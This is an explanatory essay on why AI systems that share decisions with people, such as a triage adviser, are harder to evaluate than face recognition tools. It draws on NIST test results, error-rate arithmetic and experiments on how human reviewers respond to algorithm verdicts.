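# Why AI That Shares Decisions with People Is Harder to Evaluate and Deploy than Recognition Tools

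## Recognition tools and systems that share a decision

A *recognition tool* is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that classifies or matches an input against a fact that someone can establish independently, such as whose face is in a photograph. A *shared-decision system* contributes advice, a ranking or part of a choice to a decision that a person also helps to make. Shared-decision systems look harder to evaluate and deploy than recognition tools, as the examples of a border gate and an adviser for emergency medicine show.

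The United Kingdom has used ePassport gates since 2008. The passenger lays a passport on a scanner and looks into a camera, and software compares the live image with the photograph on the passport's chip. Neal (2024), then the government's inspector of borders and immigration, reported 293 gates in 21 British ports in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*. If the checks succeed, the exit doors open automatically, according to the travellers' leaflet *e-Passport Gate Guidance*. If not, the passenger goes to an officer.

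A triage adviser, by contrast, helps a medic decide who needs care first when there are several casualties and the medic can treat only one at a time. It takes in pulse, breathing and visible injuries and proposes an order of treatment, which the medic can follow, change or ignore. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, has funded work on AI for triage under its In the Moment program.

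Three properties separate the face matcher inside the gate from the triage adviser. The first is that a tester can check the matcher's answer. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and the independently established answer used to score the software's output is called the *ground truth*. Nobody has it when a passenger stands in the gate, but a tester can collect thousands of pairs of photographs of known people, run them through the software and count the errors. There is no ground truth for "treat the man with the leg wound first". If the other casualty dies while waiting, the medic still does not know whether the opposite order would have saved her or lost them both. Two competent medics may also have different goals, one wanting the most survivors and the other wanting to help the worst injured.

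The matcher also takes two images and returns a score or a yes or no, both in the test and at the airport. Operators help keep the images uniform by having passengers stand on footprints on the floor, take off hats and glasses, and look at the camera until a light turns green. A triage adviser has to work with whatever the medic has had time to measure in patients whose condition is changing, and the medic may ask it for a reason or enter a correction. Its testers must first decide which of these exchanges to include.

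Finally, the matcher gives the same pair of images the same score whoever is on duty, but the triage adviser's results depend on *reliance*, or how far a person's decision follows the AI's output. A medic overrelies by following wrong advice and underrelies by rejecting right advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This concern predates modern AI. Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in general in 1997, called overreliance "misuse" and warned that it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

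### The four stages of automation

"Decision" is a broad term, and a model from human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, helps to break it down. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four stages, based on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Analysis includes prediction as well as diagnosis. A designer can automate more or less of each stage. At the decision stage, for example, software might recommend an action and wait, or act after a set time unless the operator vetoes it.

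| Stage | Border gate | Triage adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The camera takes a live image; the scanner reads the chip | Sensors and the medic supply vital signs and injuries |
| Analysing it | Software compares the two faces and checks the passenger's records | Software estimates how badly off each casualty is |
| Selecting a decision | A rule set in advance: admit, or refer to an officer | Software proposes an order; the medic settles it |
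| Carrying it out | The doors open | The medic treats the patient |

The gate automates more than the adviser. It takes ordinary cases through all four stages without human involvement, whereas the adviser stops halfway through the decision. So the amount of automation cannot explain why the adviser is harder to judge.

Sebok and Wickens (2017) offer a better explanation in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*. The two stages before a recommendation typically have a ground truth. A diagnosis, for example, eventually turns out right or wrong, however uncertain it was at the time. A system that recommends an action under uncertainty must also assign values to the possible outcomes. A recognition tool supplies only a belief, but *Human Decision Making*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, describes an explicit decision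 as one in which a person consciously combines beliefs and values to choose a course of action.

Sebok and Wickens give the example of an assistant that recommends treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the condition, *M* the harm of leaving the condition untreated and *U* the harm of treating someone who does not need it. Treatment is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *U*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *U* / (*U* + *M*). A physician who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment will treat at any probability above 10 per cent. Software built on a ratio of four to one will recommend treatment only above 20 per cent. If the probability is 15 per cent, the physician will treat and the software will advise against it. They differ only in how they weigh the two harms, so more data on the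 disease would not settle the disagreement. Sebok and Wickens conclude that users will more often find automation of the later stages "wrong", and that its reliability is harder to quantify.

The gate also reaches the later stages, but it avoids most of this trouble because officials settled the values beforehand. They decided who may use the gates, how close a match has to be and what sends a passenger to the desk, and the software applies the rule. Anyone who objects to the rule is disagreeing with the officials, and a tester can still measure how accurately the gate matches faces. The triage adviser, however, has to weigh one casualty against another in combinations that nobody listed in advance.

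The stages also matter for deployment. Sebok and Wickens report a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), who pooled more than a dozen experiments in which the automation sometimes failed. As the automation did more of the work, or moved into the later stages, routine performance improved but performance after a failure got worse. Operators had lost track of the situation, especially when the degree of automation was higher. A trial made up of routine cases would therefore favour the most automated design and fail to show its main drawback.

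Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models built on human information processing, like this one, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained artificial situations to real operating environments. Their criticism is a reason for caution about the experimental trade-off, because much of the evidence for it comes from simplified tasks. It matters less when the four stages are used only to describe which part of the work the machine does.

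### Advice, deferral and delegation

People and machines can share a decision in several ways. With *advice*, the system suggests an answer in every case and the person decides. With *deferral*, the system handles the cases it can and passes the hard ones to a person. With *delegation*, the person hands over the decision and the system's choice stands.

The triage adviser gives advice, while the gate as a whole defers hard cases to an officer, and a case can be hard for several reasons. The British government's guidance *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists common reasons for being sent to an officer: a changed appearance, a damaged chip, a missing electronic travel permission, a question about how a child and an adult are related, and further enquiries for border security. Most of these have nothing to do with how alike two faces look. Neal found that out-of-date entries on Home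 Office systems were still causing the gates to refer some passengers who had permission to stay in the UK, which even near-perfect face matching would not have prevented.

Researchers can also train a model to choose which cases it passes to a person. Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues, in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*, cite "learning to defer", by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, as one way to do this. But they consider deferral too limited a form of cooperation, and would like a person and a machine to exchange what each knows about a case. That would make evaluation harder. Under simple deferral, an evaluator can at least list which cases went to whom, but after a long exchange it may be impossible to tell whose judgment the outcome reflects.

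Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) formalize the same contrast in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They use "reliance" narrowly, for interactions in which the final answer is either the person's own or the machine's. Reliance is appropriate when a person starts out wrong and adopts the machine's correct answer, or starts out right and rejects the machine's wrong one. Richer interaction allows a final answer that neither would have given alone, and researchers hope it will produce complementarity, in which person and AI together do better than either does alone. Scoring either kind of interaction requires ground truth, which the person does not yet have when deciding.

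Researchers have not settled on a name for people and machines working together. Wilson and colleagues list symbiosis, mixed initiative, cooperation, collaboration and hybrid among the terms in use. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the dispute over whether AI should be a tool or a colleague to two computing pioneers of the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart and J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider wanted a colleague, but he still left people to set the goals, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations. An AI triage adviser with built-in priorities about whom to save first takes over some of that work.

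In medicine, "shared decision-making" usually means that a patient and a clinician choose a treatment together, taking into account what the patient cares about. A hospital can practise this without any AI, and it can also install an AI adviser that shares decisions with doctors while patients have no say.

### Perception, judgment and prediction

AI systems can also be sorted by task. In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a talk that TIME dates to 2019, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan distinguished perception, the automation of judgment and the prediction of social outcomes. He saw genuine and rapid progress in perception, which includes face recognition, speech to text and medical diagnosis from scans. He attributed this progress to the lack of ambiguity, because each pair of face images used in training has a true answer, and software with enough data and computing power will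 learn what distinguishes one face from another.

Narayanan argued that some error is inevitable in automated judgment, which includes spam filtering, essay grading and hate speech detection, because reasonable people can disagree about the correct decision. In *A sneak peek into the book*, he and Sayash Kapoor added that a model can learn the line between acceptable and unacceptable posts from thousands that human moderators have labelled, but someone has to draw that line first, and new cases keep calling it into question.

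Narayanan was most doubtful about predicting social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime or do well in a job. He cited a mass collaboration in which 457 researchers competed to predict how children would fare, using some 13,000 pieces of information about each family. The best models hardly beat a linear formula with four variables. He also cited COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It used 137 features and was right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a formula that used only age and the number of earlier offences. In his view, even those figures overstate the tools' accuracy, because the records show who was arrested again, not who offended again.

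Narayanan called the division crude but useful, which seems fair. His accuracy figures come from 2010s techniques, and he has since told Fortune that his criticism largely does not extend to generative AI, which produces text and images. A weak prediction also doesn't prove that people would do better without it. Narayanan himself remarked that simple formulas often beat experts, whose judgments vary from day to day. The reason behind the division holds up best, namely that tasks differ in what would make an answer correct.

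Narayanan's division separates two kinds of task that the four stages group together. A forecast of reoffending and a face match both belong to the analysis stage, but the forecast concerns the future and the match concerns a present fact. The outcome needed to check the forecast may be known only years later, in distorted form, or not at all. The triage adviser doesn't fit into a single category of Narayanan's division. Reading a wound from an image is perception, estimating the chance of surviving the next hour is prediction (though hardly a social one), and deciding the order of treatment is judgment. A tester could find that the system scores respectably on reading wounds and still know little about how well it orders treatment.

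### The technology or its use

The thesis to be tested is that shared-decision systems are harder to evaluate and deploy than recognition tools because their worth depends on values, on how people use them, and on outcomes that often go unobserved. The main objection is that the difference may come from the use rather than the technology.

Several sources support the challenge. Ferrario and colleagues list facial assessments by forensic experts among the typical cases of joint decisions by people and AI. The expert might use the same face matcher as a border gate, but would treat its score as one piece of advice among others. Murray, reporting on a talk that Narayanan gave at MIT, describes two kinds of failure. Some AI tools do not work, and others work exactly as claimed but people use them in the wrong way. The British gates have problems of the second kind. Neal's inspectors examined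 the staff around the gates, not the technology. They found that officers watched the monitors for too long at a stretch and that too few colleagues were in the queue looking out for vulnerable travellers, problems that no test of the face matcher could have revealed. Neal judged the protection of the border "neither effective nor efficient".

Yet the challenge does not remove every difficulty. If the medic delegates the whole decision, so that the adviser's order stands, reliance is no longer a concern because no one is left to rely on the output. But the evaluator still has no answer key and still has to say whose values the order should follow. In the forensic expert's case, whether the two faces belong to one person remains a matter of fact, and the new difficulty is how the expert uses the score.

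The difficulties therefore have different sources. Overreliance and underreliance come from how people use a tool, and can occur with any tool. The missing ground truth comes from the question people are trying to answer, whatever software they use. So "recognition tool" and "shared-decision system" describe the job a system does, and the same software can be either. Face matching allows a fairly direct check of this thesis, since the same technology is used at gates and in criminal investigations. If the thesis is right, measuring how well the software matches faces should be manageable in both settings, and the difficulties should begin when an investigator acts on the match.

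## How face recognition is specified and tested

Testers of face recognition use an international standard that defines what the software produces and what counts as an error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests.

### From photograph to decision

A face comparison has five steps. A camera supplies an image. The software finds the face and computes a *template*, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person and different for photographs of two people. It then compares two templates to produce a *similarity score*. One common method treats each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and scores the angle between the arrows. A score at or above a *threshold*, which the operator chose beforehand, counts as a match. The last step is the decision, which at a border gate means opening the doors or sending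 the passenger to an officer.

Developers choose their own scales for the score. The examples in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000. The score isn't a probability, so 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance that the faces belong to one person. A threshold that suits one product may be wrong for another, or for the next version of the same product.

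The software can make two kinds of mistake. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts as the same person. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. For a threshold *T*:

- false match rate = different-person comparisons scoring *T* or more ÷ all different-person comparisons
- false non-match rate = same-person comparisons scoring below *T* ÷ all same-person comparisons

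Suppose a tester compares a million pairs of photographs of different people and 10,000 pairs of the same person. Ten of the different-person pairs reach the threshold, and 20 of the same-person pairs fall short of it. The false match rate is then 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000, and the false non-match rate is 0.2 per cent. If the tester raises the threshold, some false matches may disappear, but more same-person pairs may fall short. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

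At a gate, a false match could let someone travel on another person's passport, while a false non-match makes a genuine passenger wait at the desk. According to NIST, operators usually start from the rate of false positives they can tolerate, either for security or to limit how many cases go to human reviewers. This is a value judgment made in advance, like the gate's other rules, and a tester can report both error rates at every possible setting.

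The gate makes a *one-to-one* comparison between a traveller and a passport photograph. Police with a picture of an unknown suspect need a *one-to-many* search, which compares that picture, the *probe*, with a *gallery* of stored photographs. Error rates for these searches are calculated per search, not per comparison. The *miss rate* is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold. The *false alarm rate* is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold.

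A British test of a search algorithm made by the French company Idemia shows how the two rates change. The Home Office commissioned the test, which the National Physical Laboratory reported in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Testers used photographs of 401 people recruited in 2022 to search a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all police custody photographs. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people not in it.

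| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 0% | 10% |
| 2010 | 0% | 5% |
| 2343 | 0% | 1% |
| 3500 | 0% | 0% |
| 6660 | 2% | 0% |
| 7727 | 5% | 0% |
| 8640 | 10% | 0% |

No same-person score fell below 3,981 and no wrong candidate scored above 3,051, so any threshold between the two produced no misses and no false alarms. The true error rates could still be above zero. Even if all 3,914 searches had been independent, a run without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.08 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The searches were not independent, because the same 401 people supplied all the probes. The laboratory also left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose faces scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person typically do.

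### How NIST runs its evaluations

NIST has tested one-to-one algorithms continuously since February 2017 and now calls the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), developers submit compiled software built to an interface that NIST specifies. NIST runs the software on its own collections of photographs, which it keeps from developers, so nobody can tune a product to them. The main collection in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Developers must show high accuracy in the one-to-one test before they can enter the search test.

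NIST tests every algorithm on the same photographs. It also adjusts each algorithm's threshold so that all of them are compared at the same false match rate. Otherwise, a vendor could advertise a very low false non-match rate by accepting almost everyone.

The false match rate also depends on which pairs are tested. Two strangers of the same sex, age and ethnicity are more likely to look alike than two people picked at random, so a test full of easy pairs would understate it. NIST recommends using pairs of different people who share those characteristics, although several of its published one-to-one scenarios match the pairs only by sex.

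The known identities come from records, which contain mistakes. If a clerk has filed two people's photographs under one name, software that correctly tells them apart is scored as making a false non-match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that measured false non-match rates dropped substantially when NIST introduced a set of police photographs with more reliable identity labels. Miss rates fell again when NIST removed unsuitable pictures, including tattoos and faces printed on T-shirts (NIST, 2021). Some of the apparent software errors were therefore errors in the test data. Such errors matter more as the software improves, since mislabelling one pair in a thousand would account for half of a measured error rate of 0.2 per cent. NIST could correct the labels because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact.

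### One-to-one results in 2026

NIST's current table lists one algorithm from each of 451 developers. *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), by Neurotechnology, a vendor that competes in the test, summarizes the table as it stood in October 2026. The "best" and "median" columns below give the lowest and median false non-match rates among all developers.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
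|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with faces turned 45 degrees or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

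The visa and border test most closely resembles what a passport gate does. The best algorithm in that test wrongly rejects about one genuine pair in 700 while accepting one false pair in a million. Ageing now hardly affects the best algorithms, although NIST (2019) named it, along with facial injury and poor images, as a main cause of the search errors that then remained.

Poor photographs still cause errors for every algorithm. The kiosk pictures come from an automatic camera with no attendant to check the pose, and many show a face tilted down or partly cut off. On these pictures, the best algorithm rejects about one genuine pair in 30 and the median algorithm more than one in eight, even though the test allows ten times as many false matches as the border tests do. The gap between algorithms also widens on harder images, with the median error rate rising from about twice the best on mugshots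 to about 17 times the best on pairs of border photographs. A buyer told that face recognition is 99.8 per cent accurate therefore still needs to know which algorithm was tested and on which photographs.

The top results in NIST's 1:1 face recognition test change slowly. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a March 2026 trade-press report from Biometric Update, found the leading group largely unchanged since January. The lowest error rate for visa and border photographs was already 0.16 per cent in March 2023.

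### Why large galleries are harder

A false match rate of one in a million is negligible for a single comparison, but a search of a gallery of a million people makes a million comparisons. If the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, the expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one per search.

Some searches will produce several false matches and others none. To find the share with at least one, take the chance that a single comparison correctly stays below the threshold, which is 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all *N* of them stay below it is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The false alarm rate is whatever remains:

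false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

With *f* at one in a million and *N* at a million, this gives 1 − 0.37, or about 63 per cent. Airline boarding is much easier because the gallery holds only the passengers expected on the flight, as NIST described in a 2021 evaluation. With 300 passengers and the same false match rate, about 0.03 per cent of searches for people not on the list would produce a false alarm.

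NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula and reasons for relying on it cautiously. Real comparisons are not independent and do not all have the same error rate. Every comparison in a search uses the same probe, so if the probe is blurred or shows a common sort of face, it may resemble many people in the gallery. The gallery may also hold several photographs of one person, and a stranger who resembles one of them will probably resemble the others.

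This clustering changes how false matches are spread but not their average number. Suppose half the people searched for have a false match rate of 1.9 in a million and the other half 0.1 in a million. The average rate is still one in a million, so a search of a million photographs still yields one false match on average. But 85 per cent of searches for people in the first group produce at least one false match, against just under 10 per cent in the second. The overall share is 47 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if everyone had the same rate. An overall figure would hide the fact that most of the errors fall on the first group.

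The formula does not work for some products. Most search algorithms compare the probe with each stored photograph and sort the scores, but a significant minority work differently. Some of these adjust the scores to keep the false alarm rate the same as the gallery grows. Testers can find out how these less common algorithms behave only by running real searches.

### One-to-many results

In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million identities, and in searches with visa and border photographs. In the visa and border searches, it made over 40 per cent fewer errors than its own 2025 entry. The company gave no absolute error rates. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* reports NIST's absolute figures by image type from March 2023, which probably overstate the errors of today's leaders.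 The table shows the best miss rate in each test. In the "with threshold" column, NIST held the false alarm rate at 0.3 per cent. The last column uses no threshold and counts a miss whenever the right person is not first in the list.

| Photographs compared (2023) | Gallery size | Miss rate with threshold | Miss rate without threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.10% | 0.08% |
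| Visa and border | 1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| Mugshot and webcam | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Visa and kiosk | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 3.87% |
| Mugshot and profile view | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 5.17% |

For the best algorithms, picture quality mattered far more than gallery size. A gallery more than seven times as large raised the lowest miss rate on mugshots from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, whereas kiosk pictures produced about 30 times as many misses as border pictures. These algorithms were tested at very strict settings. By the formula above, holding false alarms to 0.3 per cent in a gallery of 12 million requires a false match rate of about one in four billion.

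People easily misread these results. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that Idemia had correctly matched 99.88 per cent of 12 million faces, but the 12 million is the size of the gallery. The percentage refers only to searches for people who were in it.

That omission matters most when there is no threshold. NIST scores investigations without one because it assumes a human reviewer will look through the candidates. The software then returns a list for every search, and if the person in the probe is not in the gallery, every name on the list is wrong and the reviewer has to reject them all. The low figures in the last column cover only searches for people who were in the gallery.

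### Differences between demographic groups

NIST reported in 2019 that most of the algorithms it had tested performed differently for different demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false non-matches and false matches have different causes. False non-matches depend strongly on the photograph. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. An operator can fix much of this with better equipment. False matches arise even in excellent photographs, because some algorithms give strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from the higher-scoring group.

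The size of the difference depends heavily on the product. On NIST's leaderboard for searches, one algorithm had a false alarm rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST had no detailed records of ethnicity, so it used country of birth instead, choosing countries with little recent migration from other continents.

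Some of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women (94,115) as Eastern European women (27,994). More women from one's own region means more chances of a false match. But if false matches occurred only within each group, and the groups had similar numbers of photographs per person, the algorithm itself would still account for a roughly 60-fold difference. In another of NIST's examples, West African women had a false alarm rate about 19 times that of Eastern European women, although the gallery held fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women.

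An operator normally cannot set a separate threshold for each group, because the system cannot adjust to whoever is in the picture. Raising the common threshold reduces false matches for the group that has the most, but it also increases misses for everyone.

The British test of Idemia's algorithm found no difference between groups at thresholds in the error-free range, because there were no errors to compare. Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, false alarms occurred in 9.1 per cent of searches for Black women and 3.2 per cent of searches for white women, though the variation across groups defined by ethnicity and sex fell just short of statistical significance. At 7727, the software found 90.2 per cent of the Black women who were in the gallery and 95.3 per cent of the Black men, a significant difference. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the algorithm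 was equitable at a suitable threshold, and the evidence supports this for good photographs like those in the test. The laboratory also warned that scores shift with image quality and that an operator may need to adjust the threshold. Such an adjustment could take a police force out of the range where the test found no difference between groups.

### A repeatable test and its limits

The laboratory reused the London Metropolitan Police's 2022 collection for its 2025 test, although the collection was originally meant for evaluating a product from another company, NEC. It could do so because neither the stored photographs nor the identities of the people in them change. Since the scores do not depend on who is on duty, another laboratory with the same files should get the same results. Testers can also run millions of comparisons, enough to measure errors that occur once in a million. The triage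 adviser would be harder to retest, because a medic who has already worked through a set of cases will remember some of them.

The same features limit what the result covers. NIST stated in 2018 that its search evaluation did not cover systems with a human in the loop, such as border gates, or how accurately people recognize faces. The British laboratory likewise did not test the officers who review candidates. Most of the photographs show people who cooperated with the camera. None of the six one-to-one scenarios in NIST's current table uses pictures of people who were unaware of the camera or ignoring it, as many people on security footage are. An earlier set of news-style photographs was closer to those conditions, and the lowest false non-match rate on it in March 2023 was 2.93 per cent, about 14 times the lowest rate on mugshots.

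Even with a good score, the share of alerts that are correct also depends on whom the operator searches for. The best 2023 result for the gallery of 12 million was a miss rate of 0.12 per cent and a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. At those rates, if half of the people searched for are in the gallery, more than 99 per cent of alerts will be correct. If a shop uses the same software on its customers and one in 1,000 is on its watchlist, 1,000 customers will produce about one correct alert and three false ones. The shop would probably do worse in practice, because the 2023 result is for mugshots, not images from shop cameras. NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

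## What changes when a person acts on a face match

Police search galleries of faces with the same kind of software that runs a border gate, but they need to stop the right person as well as know whether two faces match.

### From probe image to arrest

Suppose a camera films a theft in a shop and the police have no name. An officer submits a frame from the footage as the probe, and the software returns a list of the most similar faces in the gallery. A reviewer picks one person from the list or rejects them all. If the reviewer picks someone, investigators treat the match as a lead, look for other evidence and decide whether to make an arrest.

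A tester can measure a face recognition system's performance up to the point where it produces a list of candidates, as NIST does. Once a reviewer has the list, the outcome no longer depends mainly on match accuracy. It depends on whether the reviewer can reject every candidate when none is the right person, and on whether investigators treat a resemblance as a lead or as proof. Even a correct match can lead to the wrong arrest in a theft case, because identifying the person in a picture doesn't establish that they stole anything.

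Some invented numbers show how little the software's score may say about the outcome. Suppose police run 1,000 searches without a threshold, and in half of them the offender is not in the gallery. Every name on those 500 lists is wrong. If the reviewer nevertheless picks someone from 30 per cent of them, investigators receive 150 false leads. If they clear nine in ten of those people, they arrest the other 15. In general:

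wrongful arrests from such searches = number of searches × share with the offender absent × share of those lists from which the reviewer picks someone × share of false leads that investigators fail to clear

This formula does not include the software's miss rate. Halving that rate would find more of the offenders who are in the gallery, but the 15 arrests would still happen. Halving the reviewer's rate of false picks would prevent about half of those arrests. A strict threshold would also help, because many of the 500 lists would come back empty. However, police would lose some good leads from poor footage.

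The 30 per cent figure is a guess, but people do find candidate lists hard to judge. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) cites an earlier experiment by White and colleagues in which participants compared a probe with eight faces selected by an algorithm. The participants were right less than 70 per cent of the time, and many of their mistakes were false matches with someone of the same demographic group.

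### How a displayed verdict affects the reviewer

Most later experiments use a simpler task, in which people decide whether two faces belong to the same person. Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to rate 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from a computer or another human. In fact the researchers had assigned the labels themselves, marking each pair "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so that they could compare answers to identical faces under opposite labels.

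| Label shown | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

To find out why the answers moved, Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs judged "same" and *F* the share of different-person pairs judged "same". The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then:

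- sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish the pairs, and a lower criterion means that they require less resemblance before they answer "same". Sensitivity was 1.38 under the "different" label and 1.24 under the "same" label, a difference small enough to be chance. The criterion fell from 0.27 under the "different" label to 0.05 under the "same" label. So the volunteers seem to have distinguished the faces about equally well under both labels, but they required less resemblance to call them a match under the "same" label.

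Overall accuracy was nearly the same with either label (75 and 73 per cent), so an evaluator who recorded only accuracy would have missed the effect. The two kinds of error matter differently to the police, because a false match can put a stranger under suspicion. But the average shift was modest, at about 0.4 of a step on the scale. Labels from a "computer" and from a "human" had nearly the same influence, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. In a follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face.

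Half of the labels in the 2020 experiment were wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used a simulated system that was right on 72 of 78 pairs, or 92.3 per cent, and they told their 129 participants how accurate it was. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, then saw the system's verdict and could change their answer without seeing the faces again.

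Advice raised people's accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. The gain was largest with the two-second pairs, where their first answers were worst. But in all three conditions, they stayed well below the 92.3 per cent the system achieved alone.

By the paper's count, participants switched to the system's correct verdict 1,513 times, only about half of the occasions when the system was right and they had started out wrong. They switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. On the pairs where the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its starting level, depending on the viewing time. So they were not much more willing to follow good advice than bad. Less viewing time did not significantly increase how often they adopted the system's errors, but with only two system errors in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

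People don't fully follow a face recognition system even when it makes no mistakes. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave participants the real output of a system that had judged all 160 face pairs correctly, and told them it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests. No participant matched the system's accuracy, although they could have done so by copying all its answers.

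### Difficult faces and bad advice

Whether people ignore an obviously poor system seems to depend on how hard the faces are to match, according to *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025). The researchers recruited 320 people, each of whom judged 30 pairs of faces from either an easier or a harder set. Most participants then saw a system's suggestion with its similarity score and could revise their answer. The researchers created the poor systems by reversing the scores of a good one. The table shows participants' average accuracy.

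| Pairs | System's accuracy | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| Easier | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| Easier | 5% | 64% | 61% |
| Harder | 95% | 58% | 65% |
| Harder | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Harder | 5% | 54% | 38% |

The people who most need a second opinion are apparently the least able to tell whether it is any good. On the easier pairs, people mostly ignored the system that was wrong 95 per cent of the time. On the harder pairs, it lowered their accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than twice as much as the good system raised it, and afterwards they rated bad systems about as useful as good ones.

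Each row of the table represents only 20 people, whose scores varied widely, so the smaller differences mean little. In both sets, 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person, so most of the bad advice was a false "different". The experiment is good evidence that difficulty makes people easier to mislead, but it provides little evidence about how often they would accept a false match.

Designers have tried giving reviewers more information. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran three experiments in which people saw a real system's verdict beside the faces from the start. The system was right on about 93 per cent of pairs. In one experiment, the researchers told people that the system was 95 per cent accurate, told them it was 70 per cent accurate, or gave no figure. Performance did not differ significantly between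 the three conditions. In another, they added a similarity rating to the verdict. Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point and people became more certain of their answers, but they were no better at rejecting wrong verdicts.

Participants in the similarity experiment scored about 29 per cent lower when the verdict was wrong. Some of that drop may be due to the faces themselves, because earlier research cited by Mueller and colleagues suggests that people and real systems tend to fail on the same pairs. This is less of a problem in the experiments by Howard and by Hua, since Howard's put opposite labels on identical pairs and Hua's recorded people's answers before and after the advice.

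How common mismatches are also affects reviewers' answers. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment without AI in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only one pair in ten was. Kokje and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they made mismatches rare, though people did lean towards answering "match". Results from passport desks may not carry over to police reviews, or vice versa, because the mix of pairs differs. Mismatches are rare at a passport desk, where almost everyone carries their own passport. A police reviewer sees mostly mismatches, because at most one person on a candidate list is the right one and often none is.

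### Evidence that review can work

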